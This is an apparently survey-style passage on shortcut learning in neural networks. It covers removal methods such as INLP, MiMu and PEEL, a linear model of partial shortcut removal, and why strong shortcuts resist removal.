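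In one test, each training image had a small dot whose colour gave away the class. Training on these images reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.1% to 28.5%, and the lens raised it back to 70.5%. Another test compared a logo with a text watermark that covered the whole image, using greyscale photographs of geese and pelicans. A network trained without either scored 78.9%. Training with the logo reduced this to 51.9% and training with the watermark reduced it to 52.4%, a similar loss. The lens raised accuracy to 74.1% for the logo and 61.0% for the watermark. It therefore recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy lost to the logo but only a third of that lost to the watermark, even though it could edit twice as much of the image without penalty in the watermark test. These shares are uncertain because there were only three runs per condition.

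A larger allowance doesn't solve the problem. In a test with dots whose location revealed the class, the best value of $\rho$ was about 2.5%, roughly the share of the image that a dot covered. With much larger values, the lens altered too much of the image and the classifier did poorly on the originals. Müller and colleagues leave shortcuts such as the background to future work. On UrbanCars, their lens could probably paint over a fireplug, but it would have much more trouble with the alley, which fills most of the image and is recognisable from many details.

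### Iterative nullspace projection

Someone who already knows the shortcut, and has labels for it, can search for it directly in the network's features. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a staged way to do this, called iterative nullspace projection or INLP. It treats the network's internal description of an example as a list of numbers $x$. For a cue with two values, such as an urban or country background, the procedure is:

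1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from $x$. Let $w$ be its weights.
2. Remove the part of $x$ that lies along $w$:
$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until no linear probe predicts the cue better than chance.

After step 2, the old probe gives every example the same score. A new probe can often still detect the cue, because several directions may each carry part of it. Each round removes one more direction.

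However, many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' averages. When the cue was gender in word representations, the single projection hid it from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and disturbed the relations between other words less. Most of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect the cue, so the later rounds were probably not removing subtler forms of it.

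#### How INLP removes core information

A more serious problem arises when the cue is correlated with the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that the probe can then give weight to the core feature, even when the cue and the core feature occupy separate parts of $x$ and the cue's part is enough to predict the cue perfectly.

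This happens because training tends to find the boundary with the widest margin, and the margin depends on the examples closest to the boundary. Suppose the cue is a person's gender and the task is to predict their profession. If profession and gender go together among the closest examples, tilting the probe's boundary towards profession moves all of them further from it, which widens the margin without making the probe more accurate.

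The projection can make a classifier that ignored gender depend on it. In a small example, each person has a profession score and a gender score, and the probe gives these scores weights of 0.5 and 1. Two people both have a profession score of 0.2, but their gender scores are 1 and −1. The projection changes their profession scores to −0.24 and 0.56. A classifier that uses only the sign of the profession score treated them alike before the projection and treats them differently after it.

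Later rounds cannot undo this mixing. Kumar and colleagues also proved that each round shrinks $x$ as long as the new probe finds a new direction, so enough rounds can reduce it to zero. To test this, they trained a classifier to detect sentences containing number words, with sentence length as the shortcut. All the training sentences had the same value of the length cue, so the classifier did not use length and INLP should have left its accuracy unchanged. Instead, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when length agreed with the label more often. They saw the same collapse on three sets of real text.

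#### Repairs to INLP

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) estimate the directions for the cue and the label together, require the two sets to be at right angles, and remove only the cue directions. In one comparison, when they raised the agreement between cue and label from 50% to 90%, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.8% to 68.4% with standard training, but only from 81.5% to 80.3% with their method. The method assumes that the network stores the cue and the label at right angles.

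In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) convert the network's features into a larger set of artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. This tends to separate features that the original neurons mix together. They then switch off the neurons whose activity correlates most with a known shortcut. On Waterbirds, switching off 1% of them raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 83.3%, using 25 labelled images per group. Because the groups were equally large, the background did not predict the bird in that sample, which reduces the risk of switching off neurons that respond to the bird itself. The accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, rose only from 20.2% to 41.2%, so the separation does not work equally well in every network. Ahsan and colleagues also criticise the feature sieve for suppressing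 features only because they are simple, which they consider a problem in medical tasks.

INLP removes only shortcuts that someone has labelled and that a linear probe can detect. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested INLP on 13 language models with concepts such as gender. After linear erasure, a nonlinear probe still predicted the concept about 14 points better than always guessing its most common value. Their method uses a nonlinear probe and restricts each change to directions in which the features of similar inputs naturally vary. It retrains the probe every eight rounds because removing the easiest signal can expose another.

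### MiMu

Zhao and colleagues try to weaken several unknown shortcuts at once. Their method, MiMu, uses two Transformers of the same design. A Transformer divides an image into square patches, or a text into short pieces called tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each patch or token contributes to the result.

The first Transformer, the source model, trains with the loss

$$\lambda_c \sum_k (\hat y_k - y_k)^2 - \sum_k y_k \log \hat y_k,$$

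where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second term is the usual classification loss. The first adds a penalty for confident mistakes, because Zhao and colleagues associate shortcuts with overconfidence. The aim is calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

MiMu then freezes the source model and trains the second Transformer, the target model, to match both the labels and the source model's predictions. During this training, it masks the attention weights at $N$ randomly chosen positions and aligns the remaining ones with the source model's by minimising

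$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\text{Norm}(a'_{t,i}) - \text{Norm}(a'_{s,i})\right|.$$

Here $a'_{t,i}$ and $a'_{s,i}$ are the two models' attention weights at position $i$, "Norm" rescales them to between 0 and 1, and the sum covers the $M$ positions where they differ most. Finally, MiMu adjusts the target model's confidence by fitting a logistic curve to its score for each class.

The mask is meant to stop the target model from concentrating on one region. Zhao and colleagues argue that masking too few positions lets the model keep concentrating on the strong shortcut, while masking too many prevents it from learning the object. In their tests, masking 20% of the tokens in text and 10% of the patches in images worked best.

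At the image setting, the mask covers about 20 of the 196 patches in each image, so it can rarely hide a whole shortcut. It hides a one-patch watermark about a tenth of the time, but a four-patch one only about once in 10,000 draws. A background that fills half the image always remains partly visible. The mask can still make a shortcut less reliable by hiding different parts of it each time.

The alignment step therefore has to deal with what the mask leaves, but it copies the source model's attention. If the source model attends to the background, the target model learns to do so too. Calibration offers limited protection, because in UrbanCars a classifier that uses only the background and is always 95% confident would be perfectly calibrated on the training data. The final adjustment only rescales the scores, so it cannot remove a shortcut from the features either. Zhao and colleagues say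 the method reduces shortcuts but does not eliminate them. They also note that one patch can contain several shortcuts, which may explain why MiMu did less well when two were present.

### PEEL

Alavi's procedure, which edits suspected shortcuts and measures the network's response, is called PEEL, for "Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn". It starts from a network with standard training and a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background, removing an overlay or changing the colours. It then works in rounds:

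1. Apply each type of edit to held-out images. An automatic validator rejects edits that seem to have altered the labelled object.
2. Measure how much each type changes the network's margin, which is the lead of one class's score over the other's. Take the average size of the change, ignoring its direction.
3. Compare this with the effect of edits known to be irrelevant, such as mirroring the image. Keep the types whose effect is significantly larger.
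4. Audit a random sample of the accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if too many of them changed the object.
5. Retrain the network on edited images, with an extra penalty when its predictions for an image and its edited version differ.

The loop ends when no new type of edit passes the comparison in step 3. The full procedure adds every type that passes in the same round, so it doesn't follow the strongest-first order of Alavi's linear model. It leaves a weak shortcut for a later round only if the shortcut's effect is too small to detect while the model still uses the stronger ones.

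The ranking cannot distinguish a shortcut from the core feature. Replacing a landbird with a waterbird while keeping the old label would greatly change a good classifier's output, so this edit would rank near the top. Only the validator and the audit prevent PEEL from training the network to ignore the bird. In a test with this edit among the candidates, the audit rejected it, and leaving out the audit made the finished network worse.

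A shortcut also survives if no edit on the list changes it, or if the edit often fails. One version of PEEL has no fixed list. It compares the images that the network gets wrong, or barely right, with those it classifies most confidently. It then uses language models to generate possible explanations for the difference and an image generator to make the edits. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of images and the successful edits are unrelated to the label. The background would still match in 82% of the edited images at the lower success rate and 56% at the higher one, so the network would still gain something from using it.

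The same version failed on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour. In one run, the audit rejected the edit that changed gender directly, because gender is hard to change without altering the rest of the face. The procedure kept only an irrelevant edit and one for beards, a minor sign of gender, which comes close to what Zhao and colleagues feared. In two other runs no edit survived, so the procedure returned the original network.

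### When to stop

The lens and MiMu train for a preset time, while training with the sieve stops based on validation accuracy. None of the three methods includes a direct test for remaining shortcuts. A validation set can reveal a leftover shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that set. Designers who want to control which feature the sieve keeps need such a set to choose its settings.

INLP's explicit test is that no linear probe can still predict the cue. When the cue and the label are correlated, passing this test requires removing too much. In UrbanCars, the car type alone predicts the background with 95% accuracy, so a probe trained on these images can fall to chance only if the features no longer reveal the car type, which is the core feature. Training the probes on a set in which the background and the car type are unrelated would avoid this particular problem.

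A gentler rule is to stop as soon as accuracy on the main task drops. Kumar and colleagues tried this with their classifier for number words. When sentence length, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 80% of the sentences, accuracy first dropped at the seventh projection. Stopping there saved the core feature, but changing a sentence's length now changed the predicted probability by about 25%, although the original classifier had not used length at all.

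Avitan and colleagues make the trade-off explicit by limiting the damage to a second concept. Among all rounds that stay within the limit, they choose the one that best hides the target. The limit protects only the concepts that are measured. When they erased gender and tried to preserve profession, their best method reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of 13 language models with a limit of 1 percentage point, and in 12 with a limit of 5 points.

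Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, check whether a shortcut has been removed by translating the network's decisions into logical rules about named concepts, such as "forest". They add sets of rules until these cover at least 90% of the examples. If the rules contain a shortcut, they retrain the network to remove it and derive the rules again. On Waterbirds, the new rules no longer mentioned the background. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the background, because the rules can only use concepts that can be predicted from the network's features with at least 70% accuracy. A background that was still predictable with 65% accuracy could affect the network without appearing in a rule. The rise in worst-group accuracy, from 63.7% with standard training to 94.4%, is better evidence that the removal worked.

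PEEL's rule depends on how much an edit changes the margin, and Alavi compares it with a simpler rule that stops when no edit changes a prediction. Suppose the core feature adds 1 to the score for the correct class and two shortcuts add 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone reduces the score to 1, so the prediction stays correct and the simpler rule stops without removing anything. Reversing both reduces it to −0.6, and the network makes a mistake. PEEL's rule detects each shortcut separately, because each edit changes the score by 1.6. When more shortcuts point the same way, changing one is less likely to change a prediction, so the simpler rule is least reliable when there are many to remove.

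## What a linear model predicts when only some shortcuts are removed

PEEL's stopping rule comes from a linear model that Alavi uses to calculate what happens when a procedure removes only some shortcuts. Each image in the model has one core feature and $k$ shortcuts, and each of these points to one of two equally common classes. The core feature points to the correct class with probability $p$, and shortcut $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$. Within each class, the core feature and shortcuts are all independent, so a misleading background doesn't change the chance of a misleading watermark. The procedure removes a shortcut by editing every training image so that the shortcut takes a random value. Alavi calls a removed shortcut "covered".

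A logistic regression trained on unlimited data of this kind follows a simple rule. Group together all images in which the core feature is correct and the same shortcuts agree with the label. The model classifies the whole group correctly if its margin $M$ is above zero:

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{uncovered, agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{uncovered, disagree}} s_j$$

Here $s_c$ is the salience of the core feature and $s_j$ is the salience of shortcut $j$. A feature's salience is the log-odds that it agrees with the label.

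The saliences add because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A core feature that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for the class it points to, and a background that is right 95% of the time gives 19 to 1. If they point to different classes, the odds are 19 to 9 for the background's class. A covered shortcut is right half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1 and its salience is 0. A feature's numerical size makes no difference, because the model gives a larger feature a smaller weight.

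Alavi checked the rule by fitting the model to samples of 100,000 examples. The rule was wrong for only 30 of 7,680 groups, all with margins close to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a data set of landbirds and waterbirds, the bird indicates the correct class in 90% of images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 80%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table shows each group's margin for each choice of what to cover.

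| Group | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only the watermark disagrees | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Only the background disagrees | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Both shortcuts disagree | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

With nothing covered, the model is wrong only when both shortcuts point to the wrong class. Covering the watermark raises the worst margin from −2.13 to −0.75, but the model still misclassifies the worst group. Covering the background raises it to 0.81, and the model then classifies every group correctly.

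Covering the watermark also makes the model fail on images where only the background misleads. With the watermark visible, the bird and the watermark together give odds of 36 to 19 for the correct class. Without it, the odds are 9 to 19, and the margin falls from 0.64 to −0.75. The model now fails on two groups instead of one. The background outweighs the bird in every image, so the model always predicts the class that matches the background.

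Ordinary accuracy, measured on new images with the same proportions as the training data, does not reveal this problem. The original model is right 96.7% of the time, the one with the watermark covered 95%, and the one with the background covered 90%. Anyone choosing between the last two by ordinary accuracy would pick the one with the watermark covered, which classifies by background.

Removing the watermark doesn't change the model's weight on the background, so this Whac-A-Mole effect doesn't require the model to rely more on the remaining shortcut. The model fails on the group because it no longer has the watermark, which happened to favor the correct answer there.

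### What follows for partial removal

In the worst group, every shortcut left uncovered disagrees with the label. The group's margin is the core's salience minus the total salience of those shortcuts. Covering another shortcut lowers that total, so the worst margin rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall. Accuracy may not improve either, as with the watermark, because the margin can rise a lot and still be below zero.

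For a single group, the result depends on whether the newly covered shortcut agreed with the label. If it disagreed, the group gains. If it agreed, the group's margin falls by $s_j$, and the group goes from correct to incorrect exactly when

$$0 < M \le s_j,$$

where $M$ is its margin beforehand. This can happen only if some other uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label, since otherwise the core feature alone keeps the margin positive. In simulations with three shortcuts, Alavi found that 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred.

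The linear model classifies every group correctly when the core feature's salience exceeds the total salience of the remaining shortcuts. Removing shortcuts in order, from most to least salient, reaches this point with the fewest removals.

These conditions specify when Zhao and colleagues' worry applies. If the strongest shortcut alone outweighs the core feature, as the background does here, removing any number of weaker shortcuts will not correct the model's errors on the worst group. But the strongest shortcut can safely stay if the core feature outweighs it. For example, if the background agreed with the label in only 85% of images, its salience would be 1.73. Covering just the watermark would then leave a worst margin of 0.46, and the model would classify every group correctly.

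### The same rule without noise

The second version of the model has no noise, so the core feature and all the uncovered shortcuts agree with the label in every training image. Many linear classifiers then separate the classes perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the widest gap between the classes. This classifier gives each uncovered feature a weight proportional to the feature's numerical size. A feature contributes its size times its weight, so its salience is now its size squared. The additive rule still applies.

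One of Alavi's simulations has a core feature of size 1 and shortcuts of sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives saliences of 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. When the two smaller shortcuts disagree with the label, the margin is 0.68. Covering the largest shortcut reduces the margin to −0.13. The two remaining shortcuts then have a larger share of the total weight, but the core's share rises by the same factor.

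A model can use a shortcut even when the core feature predicts every label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their shortcut was ten times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label in about 90% of 1,000 training examples. Because of this difference in size, the model needs only a tenth of the weight on the shortcut to get the same effect as from the core feature. It can then fit the examples where the shortcut is wrong by using random noise in its other 298 inputs. Training accuracy reached 100%, but accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

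Puli and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, a classifier with exactly the same margin on every training example would use only the core feature. So the data contained enough information to avoid the shortcut, and the model failed because training favored wide margins. Alavi's noiseless results therefore also depend on how the model is trained.

### Finding the most salient shortcut

Randomising a shortcut reverses it in half the images, and each reversal changes the model's score by twice the shortcut's salience. The average change therefore equals the salience, which is 2.94 for the background and 1.39 for the watermark. Covering the background doesn't change the figure for the watermark. A procedure that repeatedly covers the shortcut with the largest average change therefore covers them in decreasing order of salience. Without noise, each removal multiplies the remaining effects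 by a common factor, so their order stays the same. In Alavi's simulations, the procedure recovered the full order in 98% of cases with three shortcuts and 94% with five. The exceptions involved shortcuts of almost equal salience.

A test that counts only changed predictions can stop sooner. In the worked example, randomising the background initially changes 13% of predictions, and randomising the watermark changes 7%. After the background is covered, the watermark can no longer outweigh the bird, so randomising the watermark changes no predictions and the test stops. It is right to stop here because the model already classifies every group correctly.

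The test works here because the data are noisy. Some images already contain misleading evidence, and in those images reversing one more shortcut changes the decision. Without noise there are no such images, so the test stopped too early in the earlier example with two equal shortcuts. The test can also fail this way on noisy data if there are many shortcuts and the sample is small, because few images already have enough misleading shortcuts.

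### How many wrong edits the model tolerates

An edit meant to change the background sometimes changes the bird too. If the edited image keeps its old label, the training data now contain a bird that contradicts its label. Suppose this happens in a fraction $\delta$ of the edited images. The core feature then agrees with the label with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta,$$

which is $0.9 - 0.8\delta$ in the worked example.

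With only the background covered, the bird still has to outweigh the watermark, so it must agree with the label more than 80% of the time. This holds as long as $\delta$ is below 0.125. With both shortcuts covered, the bird only has to do better than chance, so the limit is 0.5. With only the watermark covered, there is no tolerance at all, since the background outweighs the bird even when every edit is correct. In general, the limit is

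$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1},$$

where $R$ is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. Each shortcut left in place therefore reduces the number of editing mistakes that training can absorb.

These limits assume that the classes are equally common. If only 21% of the birds were waterbirds, the model would start with log-odds of 1.32 in favour of landbirds, and the margin for every group of waterbirds would fall by that amount. Covering only the background would no longer be enough, and the limit with both shortcuts covered would fall from 0.5 to 0.14. Alavi derived this correction after the original limits proved too optimistic for a deep network trained on bird photographs.

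The limits also assume that every training image is edited. If only half were edited, the background would still agree with the label in 72.5% of images and have a salience of 0.97. The worst margin would then be −0.16, so the model would misclassify the worst group even if the edits were perfect.

Without noise, a single wrong edit can make the model ignore the core feature. The uncovered shortcuts fit every edit, including the wrong one that the core feature doesn't fit, so the max-margin classifier can put all its weight on them. In one simulation, a single wrong edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights helped, and the strongest one tested let the model tolerate up to 30 wrong edits. A genuine image in which an uncovered shortcut points to the wrong label also helps, because the shortcuts then no longer fit every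 example.

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Independence

In both versions of Alavi's model, removing one shortcut never gives another more weight relative to the core feature. This changes when the shortcuts are correlated with each other. In an extreme case, the background and the watermark always point to the same class and are right in 95% of images, so together they predict the class no better than either one alone. Covering the watermark then moves all of its weight to the background, and the worst margin stays at −0.75.

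*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) describes a linear regression with three core features, two shortcuts and one training example. In the training example, the first core feature and both shortcuts equal 1, the other core features equal 0, and the target is 2. The regression fits this with the smallest possible weights, which are 2/3 on each of the three nonzero inputs. Without the second shortcut, it puts a weight of 1 on each of the two remaining nonzero inputs, so its reliance on the first shortcut rises by half.

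They found a similar but small effect in photographs of celebrities. Their network had to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings and hair colour as shortcuts. Removing the hair colour shortcut reduced accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Removing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy when the core features determine the target exactly. With fewer training examples than features, the data leave some core weights undetermined, and a shortcut can happen to supply the missing information. In another example, the target is $2z_1 + 2z_2$, but $z_2$ is zero in the only training example. A regression on the core features alone gives $z_2$ no weight. A regression that can also use the shortcut $z_1 + 2z_2$ gives it a weight of 1 and predicts every target correctly.

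Khani and Liang tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the left digit was the label and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. Removing the right digit reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs but fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching ones. The drop in overall accuracy shrank as the training set grew, so it cannot appear in a model with unlimited data.

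#### An intact core

The additive rule applies only to images in which the core feature is correct. In the worked example, the bird points to the wrong class in 10% of images, perhaps because it is partly hidden. When both shortcuts agree with the label, together they correct that mistake, but covering the background prevents this. Ordinary accuracy therefore falls from 96.7% to 90%, and removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy even on images in which no shortcut misleads. Worst-group accuracy is still guaranteed never to fall if the core feature is wrong equally often in every group.

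#### Linearity

In Alavi's model, the core's salience doesn't depend on which shortcuts are present. Fazla and Hashemi make a similar assumption for networks with several shortcuts in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They treat a network's output as the sum of a core part and a separate part for each shortcut.

This assumption may fail when the core feature is harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a core feature that depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input predicts the label by itself. The paper proves that a number of examples that is enough to learn this feature alone is no longer enough when the data also contain a linear shortcut. The shortcut then keeps the network from learning the core feature, rather than just outweighing it. In such a case, removing a strong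 shortcut could help more than the additive rule predicts, and removing only weak ones could help less.

### Telling the core feature from a shortcut

These calculations all assume that someone knows which feature is core. In the worked example, ranking the features by output change would put the bird between the background and the watermark, so the ranking alone would not identify the bird as the core feature.

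More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone cannot determine which features are core. Their example has one feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time and another that agrees 85% of the time. Two different explanations fit these data:

- The first feature is core. The second is a shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
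- The second feature is core. The first is a shortcut that agrees 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

Once the halves are mixed, both explanations produce exactly the same data. Alavi adds that no classifier can do well under both. When the two features disagree, the explanations assign opposite correct labels, so a classifier's accuracies on those images under the two explanations add up to 100%.

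Lin and colleagues built both cases with coloured digits, making shape the core feature in one data set and colour in the other. When shape was core, as in Creager and colleagues' test, EIIL again did far better than standard training. When colour was core, EIIL scored 17.8% and standard training scored 80.1%. A method given the true division of the data did well in both cases, scoring 66.4% with shape as the core feature and 84.7% with colour.

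Identifying the core feature therefore requires outside information. Lin and colleagues suggest using the time or place at which each example was collected. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) argues, however, that checking whether such information is adequate requires further assumptions. The reweighting method in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) gets its outside information from a validation set with group labels, which it uses to choose settings. PEEL relies on its list of edits and its checks on them.

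Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use extra labels that are available only during training. For eye scans, these might include the type of camera and the patient's sugar intake. The camera affects how the scan looks, but sugar intake probably affects it only through the disease. Their method therefore tries to keep the camera label and discard the sugar label, using two statistical tests:

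1. Discard a label if it is unrelated to the diagnosis once the other extra labels are known.
2. Keep a remaining label only if it is still related to the image once the diagnosis and the other extra labels are known.

The second test uses a network's predictions of the extra labels in place of the image, because such tests work poorly on raw images. In an experiment with bird photographs, 2 of 12 extra labels marked real shortcuts, and the method found both in all ten runs. When the test used the raw images instead, it found both in only one run.

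Zheng and Makar call the selected set of shortcuts sufficient, but their condition differs from Alavi's. They want the model's average loss to stay the same when the shortcuts change, so they aim to include every shortcut that affects the image, however weak, and discard labels that don't affect it, however closely these are related to the diagnosis. Alavi requires only that the final decision be correct, so a weak shortcut may remain in the model if the core feature outweighs it, although it still changes the model's confidence. Zheng and Makar's method also needs training examples of every combination of label and shortcut, so it cannot separate a shortcut from a label that it always accompanies.

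## Why a strong shortcut is learned early and resists removal

A strong shortcut accompanies the label in almost every training example, so a removal method has only a few conflicting examples to work with. Researchers have also blamed penalties that shrink weak signals more than strong ones, and the order in which networks learn.

### Too few counterexamples

Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training examples. Reweighting makes it uninformative when the conflicting examples together count as much as the aligned ones, so each conflicting example needs a weight of $\rho/(1-\rho)$. For 10,000 training examples, the numbers are:

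| Agreement | Conflicting examples | Weight of each | Equivalent number of equally weighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 95% | 500 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 199 | 199 |

The last column, $4\rho(1-\rho)$ times the number of examples, is the size of an unweighted sample whose average would have about as much random error as the weighted average. At 99.5% agreement, 50 images carry half of the total weight. If five of them were mislabeled, those five would carry 5% of the weight while making up 0.05% of the data.

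A large network can also memorise the 50 images. Their losses are then close to zero, so multiplying them by 199 changes little, and the network can keep using the shortcut for everything else.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the model and found that large models had higher error on the worst group than small ones, even though every group had equal total weight. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in the worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fit all the training data.

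The researchers then built artificial data to find the cause. Each of 3,000 examples had 100 noisy core inputs and 100 much cleaner shortcut inputs, and the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of examples. Large models again did worse on the worst group, with an error of about 55% against 28.5% for the best small model. The harm disappeared when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made the shortcut agree with the label only half the time. It also disappeared when the shortcut inputs were noisy enough compared with the core inputs, so a shortage of counterexamples is not enough to cause the harm.

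Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a preference for solutions that require less memorising. In their artificial data, the best rule based on the core inputs would get about 16% of examples wrong because of noise, leaving roughly 476 to memorise. The shortcut leaves only the 300 examples that conflict with it. With 80% agreement it would leave 600, and using the core feature would require less memorising. This count is only a rough guide, since some examples are harder to memorise than others, but it shows how a model can come to rely on a stronger shortcut instead of the core feature even when every group has equal weight.

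Discarding aligned examples until the groups were the same size worked much better than reweighting. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Stronger shortcuts require discarding more data. Balancing 10,000 examples this way keeps 4,000 if the shortcut agrees with the label on 80% of them, and 100 if it agrees on 99.5%.

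### Uniform penalties

Many training methods penalise large weights to discourage overfitting, and some researchers have used such penalties against shortcuts. Ridge regression, for example, adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. If the inputs are uncorrelated, it multiplies the weight that ordinary regression would give each input by

$$\frac{d}{d+\lambda},$$

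where $d$ is the input's variance. With $\lambda = 1$, an input with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. A penalty that treats all weights alike therefore removes weak cues and mostly spares strong ones. A weak core feature fades too. Raising $\lambda$ to 9 would halve the strong cue's weight but leave a core feature of variance 0.25 with less than 3% of its own. "Strong" here refers to a cue's numerical size, which is closer to availability than to predictivity.

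Correlation makes matters worse. Suppose the core feature determines the target exactly, the shortcut has a correlation of $r$ with it, and both have variance 1. Ordinary regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. Ridge regression gives the shortcut

$$w_s = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+r}{1+r+\lambda} - \frac{1-r}{1-r+\lambda}\right).$$

The two fractions are the shrinkage factors for the sum of the two features and for their difference. The difference varies less, so it shrinks more, but only the difference distinguishes the core feature from the shortcut. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, the shortcut gets a weight of 0.08 and the core feature 0.49. With $r = 0.9$, the weights are 0.28 and 0.37. The penalty makes the model rely on a shortcut to which ordinary regression gives no weight, and the model relies on it more when the correlation is stronger.

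Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied linear models whose inputs were known core features, unknown core features and a shortcut. They state that a ridge penalty cannot increase the shortcut's weight. The example above is an exception because their argument establishes shrinkage only for independent directions in the data, and a correlated shortcut mixes several directions. In their experiments, too, when the shortcut was correlated with unknown core features, ridge increased the model's dependence on it.

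The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes and therefore favours using few inputs. It also put the weight on the shortcut, because in this experiment the shortcut carried similar information to two unknown core features. Ridge and the lasso worked in the linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with known core features, whose weights they left unpenalised, but they failed in a neural network under the same conditions.

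One method succeeded on all three artificial linear data sets that Hong and colleagues tried. It penalises each input according to an estimate of its causal effect. However, they set this estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which identified the shortcut in advance. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words served as the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut also made predictions worse.

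#### Choosing the penalty by test accuracy

In the two-feature example with $r = 0.9$, the shortcut's weight rises from 0 to a peak of 0.31 at $\lambda = 0.44$, then falls to 0.07 at $\lambda = 10$, where the core feature's weight has also fallen, to 0.08. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that a similar pattern occurs with many inputs. They measured reliance on the shortcut by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one, for example by pasting a truck over a boat's background, and checking whether the output still followed the original label.

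With no penalty and more examples than inputs, average reliance on the shortcut was zero. Under certain conditions, including having enough examples, the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance is still rising as the penalty grows. Tuning the penalty on such data therefore selects a model that uses the shortcut. Only very large penalties bring reliance back to zero, by shrinking all the model's outputs.

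Bombari and Mondelli also used photographs of boats and trucks to test the effect of variance. When they evened out the variation in the backgrounds so that no pattern dominated, the model relied less on the background.

Large models still rely on shortcuts when the penalty is left out. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide network with random, fixed hidden weights makes almost the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when trained without one. Ordinary two-layer networks also still relied on shortcuts when the explicit penalty was close to zero.

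### Learning order

#### Gradient starvation

With the usual classification loss, each example influences the next update in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. At first $p$ is about 0.5. If the network learns to classify an image of a sedan in an alley with 99% confidence from the alley alone, the image's influence drops from 0.5 to 0.01. The image then does little to help the network learn the car's body, even though the body is clearly visible.

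*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples and the network is wide enough to behave like a linear model. The proof doesn't depend on which feature is core, so a strong shortcut can starve a weaker shortcut, which may develop only once the strong one is gone.

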